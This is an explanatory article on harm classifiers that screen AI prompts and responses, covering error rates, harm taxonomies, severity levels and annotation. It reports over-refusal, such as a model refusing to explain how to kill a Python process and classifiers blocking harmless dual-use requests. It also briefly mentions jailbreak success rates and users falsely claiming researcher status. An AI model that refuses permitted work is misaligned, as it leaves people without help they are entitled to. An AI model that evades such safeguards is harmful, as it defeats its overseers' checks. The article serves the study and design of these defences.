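# Harm classifiers for AI prompts and responses: categories, confidence scores and retraining from feedback

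## What a harm classifier does and how its errors are counted

A harm classifier, also called a guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text from a conversation with an AI system as harmless or as a particular kind of harmful content. The text can be the user's prompt, the AI model's response, or both together (the exchange). Companies that offer AI models to the public run these classifiers alongside the models, and their software acts on the label, for instance by stopping the response.

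Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, and the classifier is a backup for when that training fails. For biology, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains the model and the classifiers separately so that they fail together less often, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how large developers screen traffic, cites a test that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran on its own system. The test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). With classifiers on input and output, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

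Automated moderation developed on platforms where people post for one another, such as YouTube and Reddit, and the early tools scored comments. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that OpenAI built for the inputs and outputs of its language models. Older public datasets transferred badly to this task because they held mostly short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, whereas the prompts were usually much longer and contained worked examples for the model to imitate. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, uses a language model to classify prompts and responses against a written list of risks. Most later guard models followed this approach, according to *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026).

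### One exchange, step by step

A harm classifier needs to judge the prompt and the response separately, because either can be harmful without the other. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which describes IBM's family of guard models, gives the example of a user who asks which qualities matter for effective leadership and a model that replies with stereotypes about two invented peoples. A classifier that checked only the prompt would miss this harm. It is also common for a user to ask for help with a crime and the model to decline, in which case the prompt is harmful but the response is not.

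When a user asks about a respiratory virus, a classifier can score the prompt before the model writes anything. It gives a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category of harm it covers. A score above a set threshold is called a flag, and the system acts on it. The classifier often checks more than the user's last message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so a document the user attached can trigger a block.

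If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer and response classification begins. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which the classifier that assessed the prompt also assesses the response, in batches of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one after another. It assesses the response together with the prompt because some answers look harmless without the question. Checking during generation also lets the system stop an answer partway, in which case the user sees part of a reply and then a block.

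In the largest systems, an early flag is provisional. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses little compute in front of a more accurate one that uses more. In one version, the first classifier passed about 10% of all traffic to the second. OpenAI uses a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. A reasoning model then matches the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

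### What can follow a flag

The operator can attach quite different consequences to a flag, and several can apply at once:

- The system holds the response back while a further check runs. If the text passes, the answer continues. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.
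- The system refuses, before the answer or in the middle of it. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract its model's reasoning in this way, with no other model stepping in.
- A less capable model answers instead, which is a fallback. Flagged biology requests to Fable go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. For requests about building frontier language models this visibility came only after complaints from researchers, as Fortune (2026) reported.
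- A more careful model answers. OpenAI began in 2025 to route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model that, by the company's account in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), applies safety guidelines more consistently.
- The operator sends a warning. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes an error and a warning email for organisations whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk, then loss of access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days.
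- The account moves to stricter settings, or its record goes to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person.
- The operator suspends or bans the account, or blocks a single end user of someone else's application.
- The system writes a log entry, with or without any of the above.

Human review depends on the last item. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where outside contractors rated Claude's answers. Reviewers received no flagged traffic, and nobody could find it afterwards without going back to the raw transcripts.

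Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A delayed answer arrives seconds late, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the company cannot currently unblock an individual end user once it has blocked their identifier. Anthropic reports on its transparency hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Roughly one in ten appeals succeeded, but that rate is a poor guide to how many bans were wrong, because there were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans, and the total includes bans for reasons other than harmful text, such as use from an unsupported region.

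### The error measures

An operator counts a classifier's errors by comparing its verdicts with labels, which a person or another model has assigned to the same texts as the correct answers. In a hypothetical service, 0.1% of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
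| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The standard terms all come from this table:

- A **false positive** is a harmless text that the classifier flags. There are 4,995.
- A **false negative** is a harmful text that it does not flag. There are 100.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful texts that it flags: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 4,995 / 999,000 = 0.5%.
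- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 900 / 5,895, or about 15%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 0.1%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. The first divides false flags by all harmless traffic and the second divides them by all flags, so in this example they are 0.5% and 85%. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading here because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than the classifier's 99.5%.

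Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, because the classifier catches more harm but also flags more harmless text. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a rule that labels anything with a large red nose a clown. The rule finds every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

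All of these numbers also depend on what content is labeled harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and that scope includes dual-use biology, meaning work that could be used for medicine or weapons. If a vaccine researcher's virology question triggers the classifier and falls back to Opus 5, it therefore counts as a correct detection, even if the researcher has no harmful intent. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless as a safety margin, so that it misses fewer harmful ones, and these do count as false positives.

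A single recall figure can also hide differences between kinds of harmful message. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial API that screens messages for fraud and abuse, found recall of 95.1% on messages written by perpetrators and 63.6% on messages in which a third party reported harm in progress. Tuzhykov had labelled both kinds harmful, reasoning that a moderator should hear about either.

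### Why most flags can be wrong

The precision of 15% in the invented example does not come from a bad classifier. It comes from there being 999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so that even a small error rate on the harmless side produces more flags than the harmful side can. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

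Holding recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 0.5%, and changing only the base rate, gives:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 99.4% |
| 1% | 64.5% |
| 0.1% | 15.3% |
| 0.04% | 6.7% |
| 0.017% | 3.0% |

The two lowest base rates come from real user prompts sampled by Markov and colleagues, who found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. The samples are several years old and come from one company, but OpenAI still described conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare" in an October 2025 post on sensitive conversations.

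Axelsson worked this out for software that detects computer break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. The same holds for harm classifiers. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% instead increases precision to 64%.

A classifier's precision can therefore be much higher on a test set than in use. On Tuzhykov's English test set for social engineering, where about half the cases were harmful, 95.7% of flags were correct. If 1% of real messages were harmful, the measured recall of 92.5% and false positive rate of 4.3% would imply a precision of about 18%, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound is 8.3%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on random posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Gemma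 3, a general-purpose model, flagged 28.1% of the posts with one kind of example in its instructions and 55.1% with another. At 55.1%, at most about one flag in 23 could be correct, even if the model missed no harmful posts. Gemini 3.5 always flagged less than 6%, so the size of the problem varies by model.

The rarity of harmful exchanges makes it harder to train a classifier, review its flags and find the harm it misses. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges from the invented service would contain about ten harmful ones, which is very few to train on. Reviewers would read six or seven flagged exchanges for each real case, and Axelsson expected that people in that position would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Missed harm is even harder to find, because only about one in 9,900 unflagged exchanges is harmful.

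A second check is also worthwhile because 15% of the 5,895 flagged exchanges are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all exchanges. A second classifier with the same error rates, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, would keep 810 harmful exchanges and only about 25 harmless ones, for a precision of 97% and an overall recall of 81%. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same texts, so the gain in practice will be smaller. False flags also become more likely over long conversations. At a false positive rate of 0.5% per exchange, a user with 100 harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, again assuming independence.

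### The retraining loop

Operators reduce these errors by repeating a cycle. They write down the categories of harm, and people or models label texts accordingly. Engineers train a classifier on the labels, the classifier scores live traffic, and thresholds turn the scores into decisions. Users, reviewers and auditors find some of the wrong decisions, and their corrections go into the next classifier as new labels or clearer category definitions. Anthropic completed one such cycle for biology in August 2026. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the constitution, the written rules on allowed and disallowed content from which they make the training data, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new data, retrained the classifier and checked it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic published no comparable figure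 for how well the new classifier catches harmful content, saying only that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

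## How harm categories are defined

The retraining loop starts with a harm taxonomy, a written list of harm categories and their definitions. Whether a label is correct depends on the taxonomy, and developers have not agreed on one. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy has five top-level categories, Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14, and a taxonomy from May 2026 has 996 labels on three levels. Some taxonomies classify text only by topic, while others also grade severity or take into account who is asking.

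### What a category needs

A category name such as "violent crimes" is too vague to label with, because a crime novel, a news report and a request for help with an assault all concern violent crime. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the definitions that MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, uses to test chatbots. Each definition describes both acceptable and unacceptable responses. For violent crimes, an acceptable response may describe the crime or give information about it, while an unacceptable response enables, encourages or endorses it.

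Exclusions settle borderline cases. The self-harm category excludes responses that encourage smoking or extreme sports, because neither activity is meant to cause injury. Hate covers attacks on people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. Even careful wording leaves gaps. A damaging falsehood counts as defamation if its subject is alive and is acceptable if the subject died at least 25 years ago, so a falsehood about someone who died ten years ago fits neither description.

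MLCommons also has rules that apply across categories. A fictional character may say things that the chatbot may not. For example, a bank robber in a story can urge on an accomplice. A chatbot may share common knowledge unless the user shows malicious intent, but it may not assemble public facts into a plan for a crime. Annotators, the people who assign labels, treat ambiguous text as benign.

Many texts fit several categories. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a training dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA that includes a question about shipping a bomb to a friend without getting caught. Annotators were told to choose the smallest set of categories that covers the text, and they filed this question under both illegal weapons and criminal planning. MLCommons' annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any category, and need not say which. HaloGuard,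 a guard model from Astroware, outputs only the highest-scoring category. That keeps reports simple, but an operator who sends self-harm cases to a specialist team would miss those in which another category scored higher.

A category also needs to specify whether it applies to prompts or responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) extends a taxonomy that its developers first wrote for prompts to cover responses. For prompts, a category identifies a harmful request, and for responses it identifies content that makes the answer unsafe, so a response does not inherit its prompt's label. The prompt and response classifiers use the same policies, so an operator can compare their verdicts on one exchange and investigate disagreements.

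### The MLCommons hazards and Llama Guard

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, coded S1 to S14. The table lists them alongside the MLCommons definitions in *AILuminate*, which group hazards as physical, nonphysical or contextual.

| Llama Guard 3 category | MLCommons group | What makes a response unacceptable to MLCommons |
|---|---|---|
| S1 Violent crimes | Physical | Enables, encourages or endorses unlawful violence against people or animals |
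| S2 Non-violent crimes | Nonphysical | The same for fraud, theft, hacking, drug and weapons crimes |
| S3 Sex crimes | Physical | The same for sexual assault, trafficking, harassment and sharing intimate images without consent |
| S4 Child exploitation | Physical | Contains, describes, enables, encourages or endorses sexual abuse of anyone under 18 |
| S5 Defamation | Nonphysical | Verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation |
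| S6 Specialised advice | Contextual | Gives financial, medical, legal or electoral advice without a disclaimer |
| S7 Privacy | Nonphysical | Contains non-public personal data that could undermine someone's security |
| S8 Intellectual property | Nonphysical | May violate someone's intellectual property rights |
| S9 Indiscriminate weapons | Physical | Enables, encourages or endorses making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons |
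| S10 Hate | Nonphysical | Demeans or dehumanises people for sensitive personal characteristics |
| S11 Self-harm | Physical | Enables, encourages or endorses suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| S12 Sexual content | Contextual | Contains pornography or erotic chat |
| S13 Elections | None of its own | Falls under specialised advice |
| S14 Code interpreter abuse | None | No counterpart |

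The two lists differ at the end because Meta worked from a version with 13 hazards and added another. According to Microsoft's page on the model, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the addition was code interpreter abuse, for systems that let a model run code. MLCommons' version 1.0 has 12 hazards, with elections included under specialised advice. An answer about voting can therefore count as harmful under both schemes but fall into different categories.

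Contextual hazards are harmful only in some products. MLCommons lets operators leave them out, so a service for adults can permit erotic writing that a children's app would block. MLCommons intends the physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum for every model in every region.

Under the rule for specialised advice, annotators check whether a response contains advice and a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A correct statement of how to vote therefore fails if it lacks a disclaimer, while wrong medical advice can pass if it has one. Annotators can apply this rule without medical or legal training, but it can miss the answers most likely to hurt someone.

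### Severity levels and the middle class

The MLCommons definitions divide each topic only into acceptable and unacceptable text. In OpenAI's 2022 scheme, Markov and colleagues divided three of their five categories into levels, some of which cover text that is on the topic but acceptable.

| Level | Sexual content | Hateful content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Involves minors | – | – |
| 2 | Shows acts that could be illegal in real life | Threatens a group or calls for violence against it | Extremely graphic |
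| 1 | Erotic, with no illegal acts | Derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | Threats or support for violence |
| 0 (acceptable) | Medical, educational or otherwise non-erotic | Neutral mention of a group, or hate speech quoted for comment | Neutral depiction in context |

The self-harm and harassment categories have no levels. The classifier gives eight results: one for each of the five categories, and one each for the top level of sexual content, hate and violence.

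The levels let an operator treat a call to kill a group differently from a claim that its members are dishonest. Markov and colleagues also found that subcategories reduced disagreement between labellers. Labellers can assign level 0 to a sex education leaflet or a news report that quotes a slur. A classifier trained on such examples can learn that the topic alone is not harmful.

Level numbers are not comparable across categories. A threat is rated at the top level under hate but only at level 1 under violence, where the top level is for gore. An operator who blocked only level 2 and above would block a graphic battle scene but allow a plain threat to an individual. The line between sexual levels 1 and 2 depends on the law, and Markov and colleagues mostly followed US law.

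Later developers added a middle class for texts that people could reasonably judge either way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model with three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application. An operator can treat controversial content as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode).

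The controversial class has a narrower meaning in practice because of how the team labelled it. The team trained stricter and looser versions of the classifier and marked a text as controversial when their outputs conflicted. The label therefore identifies texts near the boundary in Qwen's training data, which may not be the texts on which different countries or companies disagree.

The Aegis 2.0 dataset has a similar label, "Needs Caution", for texts with too little context to judge. NVIDIA's researchers counted these texts as safe in all their reported experiments and left the stricter variant for later, so their results do not show how well an operator could use the label to adjust strictness. Researchers also cannot use most public test sets to measure how a classifier performs as an operator becomes stricter or more lenient. *FlexGuard* (2026) points out that even those with severity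 labels use a fixed setup.

### Few categories or many

Aegis 2.0 began with 12 core categories, which NVIDIA's researchers chose largely for their overlap with lists from OpenAI, Google, Meta and MLCommons. Annotators who found a harmful text that fitted none of these categories could choose "Other" and describe the risk in their own words. The researchers then sorted these descriptions into nine further categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and high-risk government decision-making. Finding gaps in a list this way takes little extra work, although the new categories contained few examples.

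The extra categories did not clearly improve the classifier. The researchers measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and averaged the results over four tests. The model scored 0.787 with only the core categories in its instructions and 0.803 with all of them. When the training data also included examples of a model refusing harmful requests, the classifier scored slightly higher with the core categories (0.813) than with all of them (0.808). Replacing the short list of category names with full descriptions of what each category allows and forbids also brought no consistent gain. The researchers suspect that the underlying language model had already learned what the names meant. Human annotators still need the definitions, because the classifier learns from their labels which content to treat as harmful.

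More categories can still be useful for other reasons. *AEGIS2.0* argues that an operator usually needs a category to tell users why it blocked a request. Astroware uses fine-grained categories mainly to produce training data. Its taxonomy, which it calls a constitution, has 46 policies (29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content), divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. According to *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, Astroware's page for its smaller model, the classifier chooses from only 29 harmful categories at run time.

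*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that most taxonomies sort texts into topics without specifying where harm begins. Each HaloGuard policy therefore states both the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, victim support, legal discussion and defensive analysis. The developers use the subcategories to generate pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, so a classifier that reacts only to the shared words will get one of each pair wrong. In Astroware's examples for chlorine gas, one user wants to make it at home to hurt people at the office, and another asks for a history class what inspectors found about its use in Syria.

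*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses three levels of categories for labelling, with 16 at the top, 126 in the middle and 854 at the bottom. One top-level category is for safe content and another is for uncertain cases. Some categories are more detailed than others, with 177 bottom-level labels for biological, medical and environmental harm and 30 for self-harm.

Naming the right category was much harder than detecting harm. Across 17 test sets, the best version of Opir averaged 54% accuracy on categories, with a range of 26% to 94%. On 12 tests of whether a text was harmful, the same version averaged an F1 of 0.80. These are different measures on partly different data, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap is still a reason for caution when an operator uses the category to decide, for instance, whether to show a crisis line or suspend an account.

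### When harm depends on who is asking

All of these schemes are based mainly on what the text contains. In cybersecurity, the text is often not enough to tell whether a request is harmful, because a company's own testers and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing. Anthropic sorts requests to its Fable 5 model into four levels by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Level | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
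|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits, escalating privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
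| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

The top level includes some things that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits them because they appear often in real attacks and can do great harm. At the next level, Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work differ only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

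A classifier that sees only the conversation cannot check either of these. Users can claim to be authorised, and MLCommons' test prompts include some in which a malicious user claims to be an AI safety researcher. For now, Anthropic blocks the whole level, which stops many attackers but also hinders security professionals. Better definitions would not solve this, because the missing information is about the user's identity.

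One of Anthropic's boundaries also changes over time. Finding a software vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk if they could. The same request can therefore go from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, and Anthropic would have to update its label.

A taxonomy also needs to state what it leaves out. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover scams without a technical element, cheating in games or solving captchas. Some of these activities fall under other classifiers, and others are not harmful in Anthropic's view. HaloGuard 1.0 is designed to detect only requests for harmful help, so it scores an insult with no request as nearly safe. An operator who used it to detect abuse as well would miss most cases.

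### One shared list or one for each deployment

MLCommons wrote its list of harm categories as a common baseline and expects some providers to be stricter. Other developers borrow a list. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model, adopts the risk categories of an existing benchmark, S-Eval, arguing that a new proprietary standard could introduce biases of its own. Borrowing a list makes results easier to compare, but the developer also takes on someone else's view of harm. Markov and colleagues warn that much of their data came from a US context and that they designed their categories to fit it.

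Operators can often adjust the developer's harm categories. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a default taxonomy that an operator can narrow, extend or replace with rules for a particular field or region. Meta lets users of Llama Guard rewrite the category descriptions in the instructions the model reads with each text. The developer still chooses the training examples, and a new description may not fully override what the model learned from them.

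Category lists can differ greatly. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which the Qwen team defines as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The team tested several guard models on its own Chinese-language set of political prompts. Qwen3Guard's largest model, in strict mode, reached an F1 of 0.886. Llama Guard 3, which has categories for elections and defamation but none for politics in general, reached 0.198. That low score mostly reflects a difference in what Meta and Alibaba want blocked, and is little evidence of how well Llama Guard detects the harms on its own list.

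### What happens when definitions do not match

Markov and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 by comparing OpenAI's classifier with Perspective API, Google's comment-scoring service. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Each system did best on most of its own labels. In the table, "approx." marks scores where the categories matched only approximately.

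| Test data and label | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: sexual | **0.97** | 0.87 (approx.) |
| OpenAI: hateful | **0.80** | 0.69 |
| OpenAI: violence | **0.74** | 0.52 |
| OpenAI: harassment | **0.62** | 0.39 (approx.) |
| Jigsaw: toxic | 0.93 (approx.) | **0.98** |
| Jigsaw: obscene | 0.84 (approx.) | **0.95** |
| Jigsaw: threat | 0.61 (approx.) | **0.75** |
| Jigsaw: insult | 0.85 | **0.88** |
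| Jigsaw: identity hate | **0.69** | 0.66 |

Jigsaw is the Google unit that runs Perspective. OpenAI had trained its classifier on about half of Jigsaw's training data, but it still did worse than Perspective on four of the five labels, partly because the two companies define their categories differently. Perspective's "threat" means an intention to hurt someone and excludes graphic violence, which OpenAI's "violence" includes, so Perspective was bound to miss some of what OpenAI had labelled. OpenAI's classifier was also better than Perspective at finding hate in two datasets from outside both companies, so definitions do not explain every difference.

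Qwen3Guard is a more recent example of changing only the definition of harm while keeping the same classifier. Controversial texts count as harmful in its strict mode but not in its loose mode. On prompts from the first Aegis dataset, its largest model scored an F1 of 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, it scored higher in loose mode (0.813) than in strict mode (0.688).

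The Qwen team reports an average of 0.900 over seven English prompt tests, choosing the better mode for each test. Keeping either mode throughout gives about 0.86. An operator can reasonably choose the mode that suits its policy, but the higher average can't be fairly compared with the scores of classifiers that have only one setting. The team found less inconsistency between test sets for responses than for prompts. It suggests that some dataset makers let borderline prompts through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others prefer to block them.

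Researchers disagree about whether to call such conflicts errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined samples from several benchmarks under one policy based on MLCommons' and OpenAI's rules and changed some of the labels. It attributes many of the changes to different assumptions about harm, and found little ambiguity in a benchmark made up mostly of explicit instructions for wrongdoing. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent mistakes and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. It judged the label wrong for 77% of the harmful texts that HaloGuard seemed to miss, but for only about 3% of its apparent false positives. Some of these may be real labelling errors, but the same pattern would be expected if HaloGuard used a narrower definition of harm than the benchmarks.

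*Shieldstral* (2026) uses separate taxonomies for training and testing so that the model cannot score well by memorising its training labels. No bottom-level category in one taxonomy exactly matches a bottom-level category in the other. This makes a good score more convincing, but a bad score is harder to interpret because the model may have misread the text or merely learned a different category boundary.

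Differing category definitions also cause problems when datasets are combined for training. For instance, *BeaverTails* has a category that joins violence with aiding and abetting, while *WildGuardMix* pairs violence with physical harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged the categories of nine datasets into 15 and found that carrying over the old labels introduced mismatches and noise, so it relabelled every text under the new definitions.

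## How prompts and responses are labelled for training

A classifier learns from the wrong labels in its training data as well as the right ones. These mistakes can be hard to notice afterwards because the texts that developers hold back for testing often have wrong labels too.

### One prompt, two responses, three labels

Annotators should label a prompt and its response separately. If a user asks how to read a neighbour's email without her noticing, one model might decline and another might explain how to steal her password. The prompt and the explanation should be labelled harmful, and the refusal harmless. If each exchange had only one label, both exchanges might be labelled harmful because of the shared prompt, and a classifier could learn to flag refusals.

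*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate label for whether the response is a refusal. It gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that answers the question and a model that mistakes it for a request about violence and refuses both give harmless responses. Only the refusal label distinguishes them, so developers need it to measure how often a model refuses without good reason.

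| Prompt | Response | Harmful prompt? | Refusal? | Harmful response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a neighbour's email | Declines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading a neighbour's email | Explains how | Yes | No | Yes |
| Killing a Python process | Declines | No | Yes | No |
| Killing a Python process | Explains how | No | No | No |

Rao and colleagues also tested whether the harm label could replace the refusal label, by counting a response as a refusal whenever a guard model labelled it safe. Llama Guard 2 detected refusals with an F1 of 0.64 under this method, worse than a simple list of refusal phrases (0.71) and far worse than GPT-4 when prompted directly (0.98). Llama Guard 2 scored higher (0.85) on harmful prompts alone, where a safe response is usually a refusal.

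It is also risky to assume that every refusal is safe. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, tells annotators to label refusals as safe. But *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports replies that open with a refusal and then provide harmful content.

Annotators asked to judge a chatbot's response sometimes judge the user's prompt instead. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. Some of them marked the response unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well.

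For NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, at least three annotators judged each exchange as a whole, so Ghosh and colleagues had to derive separate labels for the prompt and response afterwards. If the majority called an exchange unsafe, they labelled the prompt unsafe and had three language models vote on the response. Training on these votes instead of the whole-exchange labels substantially improved response classification. Some prompt labels are still doubtful, because the researchers reasoned that a prompt that draws out a harmful response should count as unsafe. That makes sense for a jailbreak, but an innocent question about leadership would also be labelled unsafe if a model happened to answer it with stereotypes.

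### How OpenAI checked its labels in 2022

Markov and colleagues describe several checks that OpenAI used to keep labels consistent. Annotators had to rely on their own judgement because the instructions were imprecise, so the team wrote detailed definitions with many borderline examples. In regular calibration sessions, staff reviewed ambiguous texts and cases where outside annotators and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, then clarified the instructions.

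The auditors also relabelled a small sample in each category. Since a random sample would be nearly all harmless, they picked ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the current classifier scored above 50%. The first ten reveal the annotators' false positives, and the second ten give an idea of how much harm the annotators miss. The team then calculated the annotators' F1, using the auditors' labels as the correct answers.

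For example, suppose the auditors agree with eight of the ten "undesired" labels. They also judge nine of the ten high-scoring texts to be undesired, and the annotators had labelled six of those nine correctly, with no false positives. In total, the annotators made 14 correct detections, two false positives and three false negatives, so F1 is 28 / (28 + 2 + 3), or about 0.85. A low score in one category shows where annotators need retraining. But twenty texts is a small sample, and this audit is unlikely to find harm that both the annotators and the classifier overlook.

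To find mislabelled texts already in the training data, the team periodically split the data in two and trained a separate model on each half. Each model then scored the half it had not seen, since a model can memorise the wrong labels in its own training data. The team flagged texts where the model's prediction differed from the label, and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts. This method catches scattered mistakes better than consistent ones, because if annotators misread a rule in the same way throughout, both models will learn the misreading and their predictions will match the wrong labels.

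### Measuring agreement with kappa

Developers often have several people label the same texts and measure how far they agree. When harm is rare, two people who label almost everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they rarely identify the same harmful texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

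A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than two people would reach by assigning labels at random in their usual proportions. In this example, two annotators label 1,000 texts:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A: harmless | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

If two annotators label the same 1,000 texts and give the same label to 960, they agree on 96%. If each labels 4% of the texts harmful, by chance both would say "harmful" for 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of texts and "harmless" for 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%. Chance agreement is therefore 92.32%, and kappa, which corrects for it, is (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. Kappa gives a better idea than the 96% figure of how well they agree on harm, because they agree on only 20 of the 60 texts that at least one of them labelled harmful. If each had labelled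 half the texts harmful, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92, so kappas from datasets with very different shares of harmful text are hard to compare.

Three people labelled each of the 1,725 exchanges used to build WildGuard's test set. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the response was harmful. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* also agreed less about responses than about prompts.

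Low agreement between annotators also makes a classifier harder to evaluate. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) treats the kappa between two human annotators as a ceiling on how well a model can agree with their final labels. The model did worst on the French labels, which the study attributes mainly to disagreement between the French annotators. The ceiling is only a rule of thumb, because a label two people agree on after discussion can be more reliable than either person's first answer.

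### Disagreement that is not error

Developers cannot tell from a low kappa alone what to fix. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish annotators who misunderstand the task, who need better training, from unclear rules, which need rewriting. Annotators may also understand a rule but disagree about what is harmful, in which case the developer has to decide how to accommodate their different views.

To tell these cases apart, the researchers fitted a short set of readable rules to each person's labels and compared those rules with ones fitted to expert labels. They found, for instance, that some annotators considered a response unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting what the user had said. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the policy had no rule on whether changing the subject was enough.

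Annotators sometimes disagree because one knows more about the subject than another. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about that risk. A majority vote among annotators who don't know the term could easily produce the wrong label.

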